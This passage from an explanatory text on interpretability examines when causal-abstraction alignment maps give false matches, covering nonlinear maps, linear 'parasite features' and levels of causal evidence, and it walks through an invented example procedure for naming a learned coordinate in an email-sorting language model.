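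Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is uninformative if any invertible alignment map is allowed. Any network that solves a task then implements any algorithm for it, under fairly weak assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as with text.
- At every layer, different inputs have different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
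- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

Because each activation identifies its input, the alignment map can act like a lookup table. For each replacement, it can compute the algorithm's answer and output an activation that makes the network produce that answer.

Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in language models that had to complete a sentence with the right name. With nonlinear maps, the outputs matched the algorithm 100% of the time, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success followed the model's own performance fairly closely. In another test, the learned map did badly on names not in its training data, so testing on new inputs can expose some false matches.

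The encoder of Goyal and colleagues is also nonlinear. Its few coordinates limit how much information it can pass on, but not how much computation it can do. The encoder itself could detect the word "surgeon" in the activations and compute that surgeons earn a lot. This is a real concern, because in their biography test the encoder recovered the two factors behind simulated answers that the language models never gave.

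A linear encoder, like that of an SSAE, can do much less computation of its own than a nonlinear one. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe the network represents the relevant features linearly, but they know of no principled way to choose a map otherwise. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network on the task. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) notes that the directions for a concept rarely become perfectly parallel in practice.

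Linear maps can also connect unrelated directions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network could appear to use a person's gender to choose between "is" and "are". Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", but later layers ignore it. They choose "is" when the second number is negative and "are" when it is positive.

| Activation | First number | Second number | Verb |
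|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −2 | −1 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 2 | −1 | is |
| The man's sentence, with the diagonal coordinate from the woman's | 0 | 1 | are |

The diagonal coordinate is the sum of the two numbers divided by √2. Replacing it raises both numbers by 2 and changes the verb, although gender normally has no effect on the verb in the network. Sutter and colleagues found such "parasite features" in trained language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore makes false matches harder to find but does not exclude them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that a match under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

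### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate what evidence at each of their three causal levels can support.

| Type of claim | Evidence | Supported conclusion | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at a layer predict refusals | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Effect under intervention | Changing the activations changes the refusal rate | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
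| What would have happened otherwise | For one prompt that the model answered, a causal model specifies what stays fixed when an activation changes | The model would have refused this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

If the identifiability theorem's assumptions hold, the coordinates an SSAE recovers are unique up to order and scale. But because the SSAE learns from associations, interventions are still needed to show that the model uses those coordinates.

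Interchange interventions are harder to classify. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues list them as evidence about what would have happened otherwise, but elsewhere in the paper they list them as evidence from intervention. The second classification makes more sense for a real network, where researchers usually test a pattern across many pairs of inputs. In an assumed high-level model, the same intervention can show what would have happened otherwise, because the model specifies everything that stays fixed.

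A factor's name can also suggest more than the evidence supports. The labels "harmfulness" and "topic" from the refusal study, for example, could easily lead a reader to conclude that the model uses both concepts. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of 53.5% of claims could suggest more than the method supported. This figure is uncertain, because seven language models repeated the classification and got results from 34% to 66%. The study assessed only the wording, not whether the findings were correct.

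### A procedure for naming a factor

Suppose a letting agency uses a language model to sort tenants' emails into "reply today", "reply this week" and "no reply needed". A researcher wants to name a learned coordinate that seems to affect the sorting. The example and its numbers are invented.

The researcher starts with blind labelling. Six people who don't know the model's task read 20 emails with high values of the coordinate and 20 with low values, then write down how the two groups differ. Four write "anger" and two write "urgency". They also do this for a random direction in activation space, because people can find a theme in almost any set of texts. If they agree just as often about the random direction, their agreement on the coordinate is little evidence that it is interpretable.

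Next, the researcher tests both names on held-out emails. Two new groups of people each get one of the names and guess which email in a pair has the higher factor value. The researcher includes 100 ordinary pairs and 100 in which the more urgent email is less angry.

| Held-out pairs | Correct guesses with "anger" | Correct guesses with "urgency" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81% | 84% |
| More urgent email is less angry | 22% | 78% |

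The ordinary pairs don't show which name fits better, because angry emails are usually urgent and a difference of three percentage points could easily be chance. The other pairs clearly favour "urgency".

The researcher then edits the emails themselves. Changing a dripping tap to a burst pipe makes an email more urgent and can leave its tone the same. Across four levels of urgency, the coordinate's average value rises from 0.2 to 0.7, 1.1 and 1.8, as Marconato and colleagues' second condition requires. Making the emails angrier but no more urgent should leave the coordinate unchanged.

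This should also hold for unfamiliar kinds of email. Marconato and colleagues describe encoders trained to recognise the shape and size of objects in the centre of a picture. When the objects moved towards the corners, the shape and size coordinates also carried information about position.

Finally, the researcher changes the coordinate inside the model. Raising it should move more emails from "reply this week" to "reply today" than equally large changes along the directions of unrelated concepts do. To check for a parasite feature, the researcher can repeat the test with only the part of the change that lies along the average difference between matched emails. In the "is" and "are" example, this part is (2, 0), which leaves the verb unchanged. If the effect on email sorting also disappears, the coordinate may combine a direction that tracks urgency with an unrelated one that changes the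 output.

If the coordinate passes every test except the last, it tracks urgency, but the researcher has no good evidence that the model uses it. If it passes only the last test, the researcher can use it to control the sorting but doesn't know what it means. If it passes all of them, "urgency" is a reasonable name for the coordinate in this model and for this kind of email.

If the labellers don't agree on any existing word, the researcher can invent one, teach it to new people using examples, and repeat the held-out test. The coordinate is a concept that people can learn if those people can predict it in new emails.
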